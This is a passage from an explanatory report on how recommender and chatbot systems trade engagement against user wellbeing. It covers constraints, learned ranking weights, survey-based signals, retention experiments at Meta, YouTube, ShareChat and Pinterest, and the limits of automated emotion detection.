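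No other mixture does better. When w = 1, the score is engagement plus wellbeing. None of the three policies scores more than 6, so no mixture of them can either. If wellbeing is −2, engagement therefore can't be more than 8.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the new objective is the Lagrangian:

L = engagement + λ × (wellbeing + 2)

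The term in brackets is the margin by which a policy meets the limit, and it is negative if the policy breaks the limit. At λ = 0.5, A has the highest value, so everybody would get A and the limit would be broken. At λ = 2, everybody would get C, and the company would give up more engagement than the limit requires. A and C tie only at λ = 1, where L = 8 for both, so a mixture of them can be optimal only there. The multiplier therefore equals the weight at which A and C tied in the weighted sum. It is also the amount of engagement lost per unit increase in the limit. If the company raised the limit from −2 to −1.9, the best attainable engagement would fall from 8 to 7.9.

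A constraint is therefore closely related to a weighted sum, but setting w = 1 would not be enough to replace it. At that weight, giving everybody A, giving everybody C and every mixture of the two all score 6, so the limit is still needed to determine how many people get each.

The designer must also choose which measure to maximise and which to limit. The company could instead maximise wellbeing while keeping engagement at 8 or more, which would currently produce the same mixture. But suppose its researchers raise the wellbeing of C from 2 to 5. If the company maximises engagement, it can now give A to seven ninths of users instead of two thirds. Engagement rises to about 8.7, and average wellbeing stays at −2. If the company maximises wellbeing, the mixture stays the same and average wellbeing rises to −1. Users benefit from the improvement only when the company maximises wellbeing, because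 a system that maximises engagement will give A to more users until average wellbeing falls back to the limit.

### Who bears the harm

The best mixture meets the limit on average wellbeing, but it leaves two thirds of users at −4, well below the limit. The other third are at 2, better off than if they had never used the feed. Their gains offset the other users' losses in the average but don't compensate those users.

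The result depends on how the company mixes the two versions. If it gave every user A on two days out of three and C on the third, and the effects add up, everyone would end up at −2. A system that assigns each user one version permanently might do much worse than random assignment, because it would be rewarded for giving A to the people whose engagement rises most under it, and some of them may be the people least able to put the phone down.

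The simplest protection is to apply the limit to each user separately. That rules out A and leaves B for everybody as the best choice, with 2 points less engagement than the mixture. In practice this is usually too strict, because among millions of users some will have a terrible month whatever the feed shows them.

Conditional value at risk, a measure familiar from finance, is less strict. It is the average loss among the worst-affected share of people, such as the worst tenth. If loss is wellbeing with its sign reversed, and *q* is the share, then

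CVaR = the smallest value, over all numbers c, of c + E[max(loss − c, 0)] / q

where E is the average over all users. The best *c* is the loss at the edge of the worst-affected group, and the rest of the formula adds the average amount by which people in that group exceed it.

In the mixture of A and C, everyone in the worst tenth has version A, so the conditional value at risk is 4. Under B it is 2. If the company caps this value at 2, the mixture fails and giving everybody B becomes the best choice. The result depends heavily on *q*. When *q* is 1, the measure is the average loss, and the mixture passes with a value of 2. The mixture's value rises to 3 when *q* is 0.8 and to 4 when *q* is two thirds or less. As *q* approaches zero, only the worst-affected user counts.

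A company could instead limit the share of users who suffer serious harm, for instance by requiring that no more than 5% fall below −3. This limit is easier to explain, but it would count a user at −3.1 the same as a user at −30. Conditional value at risk also measures how far users fall.

B has looked safe so far under the assumption that a version affects all its users equally. Its average of −2 could instead come from 90% of users being unaffected and 10% being at −20. The conditional value at risk for the worst tenth would then be 20. If A harmed every user by 4, its value would be only 4, and B would be far more dangerous.

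Experiments can measure how wellbeing is distributed within each group, but not how much a feed harmed each person, because nobody can use both versions under the same circumstances. Suppose a new version raises wellbeing from −2 to 2 for half of users and lowers it from 2 to −2 for the other half. The distribution is unchanged, so a survey comparing the groups would find no difference, even though half the users are worse off. A limit based on such a survey protects people who are doing badly for any reason, which may be a good aim, but they aren't necessarily the people the feed has harmed.

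### Strict priority

A strict priority order allows no trade-offs. If wellbeing comes first, the rule is:

find the policies with the highest wellbeing, then choose the one among them with the highest engagement.

The company would choose C. If engagement came first, it would choose A. Whichever measure comes second serves only to break ties.

This rule can sacrifice a lot of engagement for a tiny gain in wellbeing. Suppose a fourth version, D, has engagement of 12 and wellbeing of 1.99. The company would still have to choose C, giving up two thirds of the engagement for a hundredth of a point of wellbeing. A weighted sum would choose C only if w were above 800. Nobody can measure wellbeing to a hundredth of a point, and Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes usually move broad measures of wellbeing very little. Random survey errors could therefore determine which policy ranks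 first, regardless of engagement.

Designers usually fix this problem by adding a tolerance: they accept every policy whose wellbeing is within some distance of the best, then maximise engagement among those. A tolerance of 0.01 selects D. With the original three policies, a tolerance of 4 gives a rule identical to the earlier limit of −2. A workable priority order therefore needs a tolerance as well as a ranking of the measures, and choosing the tolerance is much like choosing a limit.

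Strict priority works better for rules that a system can check with certainty. Before X scores any posts, it removes those from accounts the user has blocked or muted, as Antipov describes, and those containing words she has muted. She won't see these posts in her feed, however likely she is to reply to them. When X only predicts that she might block the author, it lowers the post's score by 31.2 times the predicted probability, and enough predicted replies can make up for that. It makes sense to give strict priority to her own decisions but not to a model's guesses about them.

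### A proposal that uses weights and a limit together

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, combine a composite reward with a constraint. They have in mind apps that support people with mental illness or addiction, where a badly timed message could do real damage. The system decides what to do partly from an estimate of the user's emotions. Its composite reward for an action is

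R = w_eng × r_eng + w_emo × r_emo − w_safety × [1 if the action violates safety, otherwise 0]

The first term rewards engagement, the second rewards actions that suit the user's emotional state, and the third is a fixed penalty for a safety violation. Suppose an app can send a distressed user either a cheerful challenge or a quiet check-in. The challenge has an engagement reward of 0.8 and an emotional fit of −0.5, while the check-in has 0.5 and 0.6. With weights of w_eng = 1 and w_emo = 0.5, the challenge scores 0.55 and the check-in scores 0.8, so the app sends the check-in, whereas it would have sent the challenge based on engagement alone.

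Keerthana and Gupta describe the reward as a balance between short-term engagement and long-term wellbeing, but none of its three terms measures wellbeing over time. Performance also has no term of its own. The basic reward covers "engagement or adherence outcomes", although someone might open a recovery app every day without following the treatment plan. They suggest learning the weights instead of setting them by hand.

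The constraint uses a separate cost, C, for ethical or emotional violations. The system has to keep the expected discounted total of these costs at or below a limit, *d*:

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

How strict the limit *d* is depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose each unsafe message counts as 1 toward the limit before discounting, *d* is 5, and the app sends messages over a long period. If γ is 0.99, up to 5% of messages can be unsafe. If γ is 0.9, up to 50% can be, because later violations count for less. A designer who lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.9 without changing *d* would therefore loosen the safety limit tenfold.

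The constraint limits unsafe actions only on average across all users and outcomes, so a few patients could receive most of them, as in the mixture of A and C. Keerthana and Gupta say the constraint guarantees that unsafe actions stay below a threshold, but they acknowledge elsewhere that their proposal would be considerably stronger if it guaranteed staying within the limit with high probability.

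The system learns with a Lagrangian, as in the three-policy example. It maximises the composite reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds *d*. After each round of training, it updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

Here Ĉ is the estimated cost under the current policy, and η is a small step size. When the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and violations are penalized more heavily; when the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

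In the three-policy example, suppose the cost is wellbeing with its sign reversed, so it is 4 for A, 2 for B and −2 for C. The reward is engagement alone, *d* is 2, η is 0.15 and λ starts at 0. The system chooses A at first, and λ rises by 0.3 per round until it reaches 1.2. C is then better, so the system switches to it and λ falls to 0.6. The system returns to A for two rounds, then C for one, and repeats this pattern indefinitely. In this repeating pattern, it uses A two thirds of the time, as in the best mixture, and the average cost is exactly 2.

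However, the limit holds for the average over training, and the company may want to release a single policy. If training stops on a round with A, the released policy has twice the permitted cost. This simple case never converges, although Keerthana and Gupta write that their method "ensures stable convergence". A system that changed its policy gradually might converge, but its designer would still have to check the cost of the final version.

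A safety violation can also be penalized twice, because it incurs the fixed penalty in the composite reward and may add to the cost C. Poor emotional fit can be penalized twice too, because it lowers r_emo and, in the simulation that Keerthana and Gupta propose, raises C.

Counting wellbeing in both the reward and the constraint is sometimes harmless. If the company's reward already includes wellbeing with a weight of 0.4, the multiplier only needs to reach 0.6 for the total weight to be 1, and the best mixture is the same as before. But if the weight in the reward is 1.5, the penalty is too high even before the constraint adds anything. The system chooses C for everybody, and engagement is 4 when the limit would have allowed 8. In a health app, the lost engagement might include messages that would have helped people.

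In that situation the multiplier should stop at zero. The algorithm that Keerthana and Gupta list has no such floor, so λ would fall below zero. A negative λ would cancel part of the safety penalty and push the system back towards the limit, as though *d* were a target level of harm.

Keerthana and Gupta propose a framework but report no results. They suggest using simulated users to compare it with a fixed set of rules, a system trained only on engagement, and a system with an emotional penalty but no constraint. The last comparison could show whether the constraint adds anything to a well-chosen penalty weight. But the simulated users' emotions improve with a set probability whenever the system "engages sensitively", so the benefit to users is an assumption of the test. They propose measuring engagement as the share of steps at which the system chooses to engage the user, whether or not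 the user responds.

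## How are the weights and the wellbeing signal learned from data?

Employees usually set the weights in a ranking formula by hand, using short experiments, surveys and their own judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer three tests for any behaviour that might receive weight:

- Value-faithfulness is how well the behaviour reflects what the user values. People may click on good and bad videos alike but like only the good ones, so a like is more faithful than a click.
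- Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to increase the behaviour without improving the item. A misleading title is a cheap way to increase clicks.
- Noise is how much the predictions would vary if the model had learned from a different sample of past data. Rare behaviours give it less to learn from, so its predictions of them tend to be noisier.

In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention. On reflection, she would value one item more than the other, and the system succeeds if it ranks that item first. Faithfulness is the average difference between the predictions for the better item and the worse one. If the errors in different predictions are independent, the best weight for the user is proportional to

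value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction.

Suppose a click has a faithfulness of 1 and a prediction variance of 1, and a long comment has a faithfulness of 2 and a prediction variance of 4. The comment should get half the weight of a click, because it has twice the faithfulness but four times the variance. With these weights, the better item comes first 84% of the time. That would fall to 80% if the designer ignored noise and gave the comment twice the weight of a click, and to 76% if the designer used either behaviour alone.

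In this model, the best weights for the user don't depend on how easily producers can game each behaviour, because both producers put the same effort into gaming and the ranking stays the same. They still have to make that effort, so they would be better off if the weight were on behaviours that are hard to fake. This result assumes that gaming is equally hard for both producers and doesn't change the quality of their items. In practice, dishonest publishers have easier ways to game the ranking, so the effects may not cancel out.

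When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it weighted each one, including the angry face, five times as heavily as a like. Milli and colleagues cite evidence from inside Facebook that the weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxic content.

They tested their formula on data about some 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they ranked widely viewed links by predicted reactions, using weights estimated from the previous month. They counted a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". Their weights produced more of this value than either Facebook's weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sites, which is more persuasive because neither outcome was used to set the weights. However, the test only re-ranked old data,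 and nobody had asked users what they valued.

A platform that asked users which posts they value could estimate faithfulness directly. If people like 30% of the posts they say they value and 10% of the others, the faithfulness of a like is 0.2. The platform can estimate noise by retraining the model on resampled data. Gameability is harder to measure, and Milli and colleagues suggest relying on interviews with producers and knowledge of the field.

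### From a survey answer to a ranking score

A platform can also predict survey answers and use the predictions as a separate term in the ranking. It first surveys users about a small random sample of the items they see. Random sampling is an advantage over engagement data, because a small share of users produces most of the clicks and comments. Milli and colleagues' formula also needs a random sample, since a survey of enthusiastic commenters would give a poor estimate of what everyone else values.

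Small changes in the wording of a survey question can alter the answers. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop whose participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. It was also hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose its wording for its own purposes. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

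Next, the platform trains a model to predict how users it didn't survey would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a model for short videos. The survey asks how well a video matches the user's interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Because answers are "extremely sparse" (Meta, 2026), the model uses the platform's existing predictions of behaviour as additional inputs. It can then score a video for someone who has never answered a survey, but it may miss dissatisfaction that doesn't show in behaviour.

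These predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though the correlation was higher in some cases. Suppose people would be satisfied with half of all videos, and the model sorts the videos into a better half and a worse half. With a correlation of 0.2, people would be satisfied with 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. That could noticeably improve a feed over thousands of videos, but the predictions are unreliable for any single video. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others.

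Finally, the platform adds the predicted answer to the ranking score as a separately weighted term. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Even if the platform surveys users at random, the people who answer may not be representative. Meta lists bias in the sampling and delivery of its surveys among the problems it still has to reduce. This bias matters more than the small number of answers, because surveying more people would not remove it.

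### A question about coming back

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention, although several platforms said they had seen it. Researchers at Meta have since published some in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They chose a question about the future because they expected people's intentions to predict behaviour better than their opinions of a video would.

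They tested the wording in half-hour interviews with eight Americans, then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared right after a video, at random positions in the feed, whether or not the person had watched the video. They asked two other groups of users whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

To correct for people who ignored the survey, the researchers used age, region, activity and time on the platform to estimate how likely each kind of user was to respond. They then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled users as a whole in these respects. Weighting can't correct for differences that the data don't record. If people who resent the time they spend on the app are more likely to dismiss its surveys, the results will still look too favourable.

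Answers to the new question had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether videos were worth people's time, and 0.58 with answers about their interests. (The paper gives confidence intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70 for these figures, so there must be an error.) Answers to the new question shared little information with clicks, likes and other engagement, which Bakhshi and colleagues present as evidence that the question captures something new. Random answers would also share little information with engagement, so the more important test was whether the answers predicted anything.

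A model that used only behaviour, content and demographics correctly predicted whether a user would return the next day 78% of the time, and adding the user's answer raised this to 83%. For users with little history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Knowing whether a video had been worth the user's time did not significantly improve the prediction, nor did knowing whether it matched their interests.

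This is good evidence that the question predicts retention, but it also shows a problem with using retention to choose a survey question. Someone who scrolls every night and wishes she didn't could honestly say she is very likely to come back. "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to a question about benefit, but this test would reject it.

For the ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate *p*, the probability that a user would say she was likely to return. They left out neutral answers, which made the model less accurate. The ranking score then changes only when the model is fairly confident:

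- if *p* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost;
- if *p* is below 0.38, it loses points in proportion to how far below it is;
- otherwise its score stays the same.

They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a positive answer. For the lower threshold, their target was for 60% of the demoted videos to get a negative answer. Ignoring neutral answers, about 40% of the demoted videos would therefore have got a positive answer from that user.

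A 14-day experiment compared this ranking with the existing one.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Sessions rose by three for every 10,000, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. The drop in complaints is larger and more convincing. It suggests the new ranking spared people some videos they disliked, but this evidence isn't entirely independent, because the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback. The experiment did not measure wellbeing, and two weeks is a short time to show a lasting change in retention. In the abstract of the version published in May 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the results more cautiously as "short-horizon retention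 outcomes".

### Choosing weights by their results

A platform can also try different weights on different users and see which users come back. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the social media company ShareChat randomly varied the weights in a ranking formula with nine behaviours for 4.5 million users over three weeks and recorded what those users did.

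Nobody can try every combination of nine weights, so the researchers estimated how untried combinations would perform. If *a* is the set of weights a user received and *r* is the outcome, the estimated reward of a new policy is the average over users of

r × (probability of a under the new policy) / (probability of a in the experiment).

If the new policy would choose a certain set of weights twice as often as the experiment did, outcomes for users who received those weights count double in the estimate of its performance. This estimate becomes unreliable when few users had weights like the proposed ones, so a lucky result could make a bad policy look excellent. Jeunen and colleagues therefore picked the policy whose confidence interval had the highest lower bound.

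Retention was too noisy for this, even with millions of users. The confidence interval for the chosen policy allowed an increase of up to 300%, which Jeunen and colleagues dismiss as impossible. They instead used a substitute measure they call a learnt reward, which is trained on past experiments to agree with the company's main goal while varying less by chance. They then tested the resulting weights for two weeks on each of two video platforms. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in each measure.

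| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who returned the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, but retention clearly rose on only one. So a substitute measure can improve without a detectable gain in what it stands for, even when researchers have built it carefully from past experiments. In principle, a company could use the same method to choose weights for their effect on wellbeing, if it had enough survey answers or a substitute already shown to be reliable.

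### The value of a user who leaves

Most of these systems still combine predictions with a fixed formula. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the small neural network that replaced YouTube's formula. The network takes the usual predictions of behaviour as input and estimates how much satisfaction will follow if a user clicks on a given video.

The method's main innovation is to also estimate the value of what follows if the user leaves the page without clicking, which earlier methods typically assumed was zero. The user may well come back later through the home page or a search and enjoy what she finds, so a recommendation should get credit only for the value it adds beyond that.

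The system assumes that she reads down the list and, at each video, either clicks, leaves or moves on. Under that assumption, the best order ranks videos by

[P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × (value if she clicks − value if she leaves).

Here is an invented example in which leaving is worth 5.

| Video | P(click) | P(leave) | Value if she clicks | Score | Score if leaving is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
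| Celebrity clip | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Documentary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The documentary ranks first because it adds 3 to what would have happened anyway, while the clip adds only 1. If the system assigns no value to leaving, the clip ranks first because people are more likely to click on it.

YouTube tested this on real users by setting the value of leaving to zero. Its overall measure of satisfaction fell by 0.46%, while the part that came from recommendations beside videos rose by 0.2%. Those recommendations were apparently credited with viewing that would have happened elsewhere on YouTube. A team that judges its work only by its own part of an app could miss such a loss. The first version of the new system raised the main measure by 0.21% over the old formula, and the click-and-leave model later added 0.66%.

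Wu and colleagues call their goal long-term user satisfaction, and cite an earlier paper for how YouTube measures it. "Long-term" overstates the period, since the system learns from the past few days of viewing and the experiments lasted about a week. The reward also covers only videos watched on YouTube, so leaving is valuable only because the user may return and watch something else. The two-selves model, by contrast, includes the value of time away to the user, such as a good night's sleep.

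### Learning a reward from whole histories

The methods so far start with a measure that somebody has defined. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, instead learn the reward from comparisons, much as chatbots learn from people's choices between responses. A "teacher" looks at two histories of app use and says which is better. The system then looks for a reward for each recommendation such that the preferred history has the higher total. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the probability that the teacher prefers the first history is

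e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two months have total rewards of 3 and 2, the predicted probability that someone will judge the first month better is about 73%. The advantage of this method is that people only have to compare two months, rather than estimate how much one video contributed to a person's month.

In Xue and colleagues' experiment, a short program chose between user histories. It gave each session a level from 0 to 5, depending on how much longer the session was than that user's average, or how much sooner the user had come back. It then preferred the history with the higher total. Like Zou and colleagues, who rewarded quick returns, Xue and colleagues treat rising activity as a sign that a user is satisfied. The method could be a promising way to learn about wellbeing if users made the choices themselves, for example by saying which of two months on the app they would rather repeat.

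Xue and colleagues used data from about 100,000 users of a short-video app. PrefRec scored 21% higher than the best alternative on session length and 55% higher on visit frequency. These scores come from past data, weighted by how closely each recommendation policy would have followed the recorded histories. The researchers report no test on live users.

Pinterest has tested a simpler approach on live users. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early behaviour that predicts later activity among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these people went on to use it on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would do so from what they did on a single day in between.

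The raw data were misleading. Clicking a lot and looking at many subjects both seemed to predict a return, but mainly because people who see more items do more of everything. Once the researchers compared each person's actions per item with her own recent habits, both signs turned negative. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth remained positive. They designed three rewards on this basis:

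- one for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, which counts for less the later they come;
- a penalty for items that people open and close almost at once, without doing anything useful afterwards;
- one for engaging with a subject unlike any of the user's established interests.

All three raised the number of "successful sessions", meaning visits with at least one action such as a save or a search. The reward for later downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. The reward for new interests raised successful sessions by 0.1% and the number of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%.

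Pinterest initially applied the penalty whenever someone closed an item within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention declined among less regular users. A short experiment that looked only at averages would have missed this decline. For these users, a glance of between half a second and a second was often followed by something useful, so the penalty was probably suppressing items they wanted. Pinterest lowered the threshold for them to half a second. In a month-long test, successful sessions then rose by 0.16%, and daily and weekly use trended upwards among both regular and less regular users.

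Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster returns and then retention. They acknowledge that the link between long sessions and fast returns is observational. For example, someone planning a wedding will save more, stay longer and come back sooner regardless of the ranking. The experiments are better evidence, but they show only increased use rather than improved wellbeing.

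*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2026) describes another Pinterest system, one that learns which saved items people return to. The system raised the number of active users by 0.1%. Returning to a saved recipe is a better sign of usefulness than scrolling past it, since the person has probably considered cooking it. But Pinterest still doesn't know whether they cooked it or enjoyed the meal.

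### What evidence would show a gain in wellbeing?

These methods differ in their mathematics more than in what they aim for.

| Method | Final target | Length of live test |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | Returning the next day and visiting more often | 14 days |
| ShareChat's learned weights | The company's main goal, such as retention or growth | 14 days |
| YouTube's Learned Ranking Function | Total satisfaction with videos watched on YouTube | On the order of a week |
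| PrefRec | Longer sessions and more frequent visits | None |
| Pinterest's downstream rewards | Sustained activity on Pinterest | 3 to 4 weeks, or a month |

YouTube's target is the closest to wellbeing, but it covers only satisfaction with items. The others treat users coming back as the goal. To claim a gain in wellbeing, a company would need to measure something outside the product, such as sleep or how people rate their lives, and compare the results between users randomly assigned to the old and new rankings.

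The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short standard for feed design, recommends a more modest check using external surveys of whether people regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. It also requires predictions of long-term value to rest on wishes that users have expressed. PrefRec's scripted teacher would fail this requirement, whereas Retentive Relevance at least relies on a question put to people. Regret is easier to connect to an app than life satisfaction is, so it may also be easier to detect, but people might not regret using an app that does little for them.

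The survey must include people who have stopped using the app. Suppose 80 users rate their lives 8 out of 10 and the other 20 rate theirs 3, for an average of 7. If a new ranking drives away half of the unhappy users, the average among those who remain rises to about 7.4, even though nobody is better off.

The experiment must also be large. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, by the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Large platforms can run experiments this large occasionally, but not for every change to the ranking.

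For everyday decisions, companies will need a proxy for wellbeing. They should check, over many past experiments, whether the changes that raised the proxy also raised wellbeing, not just whether happier people score higher on it. ShareChat's researchers built their learnt reward from past experiments in a similar way, but used the company's own goals as the standard. Companies also have to repeat the check once the ranking starts to maximise the proxy, because producers will adapt to it and the system may find ways to raise it that don't benefit users.

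The clearest evidence would come from a change that makes people use the app less. Suppose a feed that winds down at midnight reduced sessions by 2%, but people slept longer and were more satisfied with their lives. A company maximising wellbeing would keep the change, even though it would probably count as a failure under the targets in the table.

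## How does a user's emotional state enter value estimates?

Surveys reach few users, and outcomes such as better sleep take weeks to appear. Signs of emotion appear much sooner because many of the messages people type or speak reveal something about how they feel. Designers can include this information in the description of the user's situation, make it a term in the reward, or treat it as a quantity that the system must keep under a limit.

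### Input, reward or limit

The framework that Keerthana and Gupta propose uses all three. Its state is s = [u, h, e], where *u* stands for slowly changing facts about the user, such as a diagnosis, *h* is her history of engagement, and *e* is an estimate of her emotions. A separate model produces *e* from the wording of her messages, her tone of voice or her own report. The value of an action *a* is then

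Q([u, h, e], a) = E[ R + γV([u′, h′, e′]) ]

where the primes mark the next step. With *e* in the state, the system can predict different futures for a calm user and a distressed one. The reward R still determines which future it prefers, so if R is engagement alone, the system will use its knowledge of her distress to get more engagement.

Putting emotion in the reward changes that preference. If each distressed step costs *c*, then

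R = engagement − c × [1 if the user is distressed, otherwise 0].

A limit on distress caps the expected discounted number of distressed steps without changing the reward. The system then needs two value estimates, one for engagement and one for distress.

### A distressed user who keeps talking

Suppose a chatbot is talking to a distressed user. If it keeps her talking, it receives a reward of 1 per step and she stays distressed. If it pauses, it receives 0 for that step and she returns to a neutral state. She then uses the app less, so the chatbot receives 0.6 per step from then on. The table gives discounted totals.

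| | Keep talking | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Distressed steps, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Distressed steps, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

A system rewarded only for engagement keeps her talking in both cases, even if it detects her distress perfectly. With γ = 0.9, pausing loses 4.6 in engagement and avoids 9 distressed steps, so it is better only if the penalty per distressed step exceeds 4.6/9, or about 0.51. With γ = 0.5, pausing loses 1.4 and avoids one distressed step, so the penalty must exceed 1.4. In general, the penalty must exceed (1 − 0.6γ)/γ. A system with a low γ needs a much larger penalty because it gives little weight to the calmer future that pausing would bring.

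A system rewarded only for engagement could gain by upsetting users. At γ = 0.9, a neutral user has a value of 6 and a distressed one 10. If a remark would earn nothing now but leave a neutral user distressed, its value would be 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 6, so the system would make it. A penalty of more than 1/3 per distressed step removes this incentive, but if the penalty is below 0.51, the system would still keep distressed users talking. Without *e* in its state, the system could not distinguish neutral users from distressed ones, so adding emotion to the state but not the reward can make an engagement-driven system more harmful.

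A limit on average distress has the same weakness here as in the mixture of feeds A and C. If the limit is 2.8 discounted distressed steps per user, the system can meet it by pausing for 80% of distressed users and keeping the other 20% talking indefinitely.

A designer also has to decide whether to penalize the user's distress itself or the system's response to it. Keerthana and Gupta's toy example penalizes engaging a user who is in an "emotional" state. If pausing carries no penalty, the thresholds fall to 0.46 for γ = 0.9 and 0.7 for γ = 0.5. This rule has another advantage over penalizing every distressed step regardless of the action, which lets a system that chooses whom to contact raise its score by avoiding unhappy people.

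All these figures assume that the system always recognises distress. If its detector catches 60% of distressed steps, the average penalty per distressed step falls to 0.6c, and the threshold at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.51 to about 0.85. False alarms raise the threshold further because they penalise neutral steps too. If the detector also flags 20% of neutral steps, the threshold becomes 0.51/(0.6 − 0.2), or about 1.28. If it flags neutral and distressed steps at the same rate, no penalty is large enough.

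The pattern of misses matters as much as their number. If the detector catches distress in 60% of each distressed person's steps, raising the penalty to 0.85 compensates for the misses. But if it always catches distress in 60% of distressed people and never in the other 40%, no penalty would make the system pause for that 40%.

### How well can a system tell what someone feels?

Most emotion detectors learn from labels that other people gave to a text, recording or photograph. They therefore learn to predict what an observer would think the person felt, which may differ from what that person actually felt.

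Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well others can identify a writer's emotions from text. They asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models from 2024 then labelled the same posts. Each group was graded by F1 score, which combines the share of the users' reported emotions that the labeller found with the share of the labeller's answers that were correct. A perfect match scores 1. The models scored 0.40, annotators of the user's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and annotators who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models found half of the emotions that users reported, and only 38% of the emotions they named were correct. Newer models may do better, but the text often leaves out what the user felt.

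In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' emotion ratings of podcast clips, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On how calm or excited a speaker was, their voice model scored 0.48 against outside observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speaker's own. On how positive or negative speakers felt, most models scored about 0.3 against self-reports.

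Agreement was much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model rated the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The best agreement on positive or negative feeling was 0.8 at level 5 and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. This is encouraging for a support chatbot, whose users often talk about serious problems, but much less so for a feed or notification service that tries to infer mood from casual remarks.

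*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similar mismatches in customer-service chats, including messages that annotators read as neutral but whose writers reported annoyance. A system that relies on annotators' labels would miss customers who are irritated but polite.

Inferring emotion from faces introduces different errors. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five models on photographs of children. The models labelled frightened faces as surprised 56% of the time and as frightened only 38%. Accuracy was 0.69 for faces with closed mouths and 0.46 for faces with open ones, a problem because crying children usually have their mouths open. Among racial groups, accuracy was lowest for South Asian children, at 0.53, compared with 0.61 for white children and 0.60 for Black children, but the data included only ten South Asian children.

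Errors like these may come partly from training data. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a very large collection of web images and found men overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones. A detector that learned this pattern might overlook anger in women. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) reports signs of gender bias in both speech models it tested. A larger penalty can't fix persistent misses like these, so a designer should check the catch rate for each group as well as the average.

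Asking people how they feel avoids the observer problem, but few will answer at every step, and the timing of the question matters. In a second set of recordings used by El-Tawil and colleagues, speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings and agreed with observers much more than in the first set. Those conversations were acted, which may also explain some of the difference. People who watch themselves are partly observers too, so a delayed self-report might look more accurate than it is.

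Keerthana and Gupta's algorithm allows the emotion model to learn jointly with the policy. If the shared training signal included a penalty for distress, the system could reduce that penalty by detecting less distress. It would be safer to train the emotion model separately and test it regularly against what users report.

### Rewards for sentiment, laughter and simulated feelings

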